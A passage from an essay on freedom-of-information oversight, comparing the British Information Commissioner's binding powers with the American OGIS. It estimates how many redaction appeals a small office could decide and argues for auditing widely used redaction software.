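More than 80 countries have an independent information office, as do Connecticut and Pennsylvania, according to the FOIA Advisory Committee. In Britain, a requester can complain to the Information Commissioner without paying a fee or hiring a lawyer. Under the Freedom of Information Act, the Commissioner can order a public authority to release information, and can serve a notice requiring it to supply what the investigation needs, apart from certain legal advice. If the authority disobeys, a court can deal with it as if it had committed contempt.

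These powers would help a great deal in checking software. If a British council blacked out too much, the Commissioner could directly demand the software's instructions, cut-off and logs. The American reporter would first have to persuade a judge that they mattered. The council could appeal to a tribunal, and ministers can override some of the Commissioner's decisions about central government.

A regulator that waits for complaints will still miss many wrongful redactions, because requesters can't see the text underneath. A regulator also needs enough staff. Suppose Congress gave OGIS binding powers but left it with ten people, and each decision took one person two days. If they each worked 220 days a year, they could decide about 1,100 cases, while agencies received 32,059 appeals in fiscal year 2025. An office that small would probably achieve more by auditing the instructions of a few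 widely used tools.
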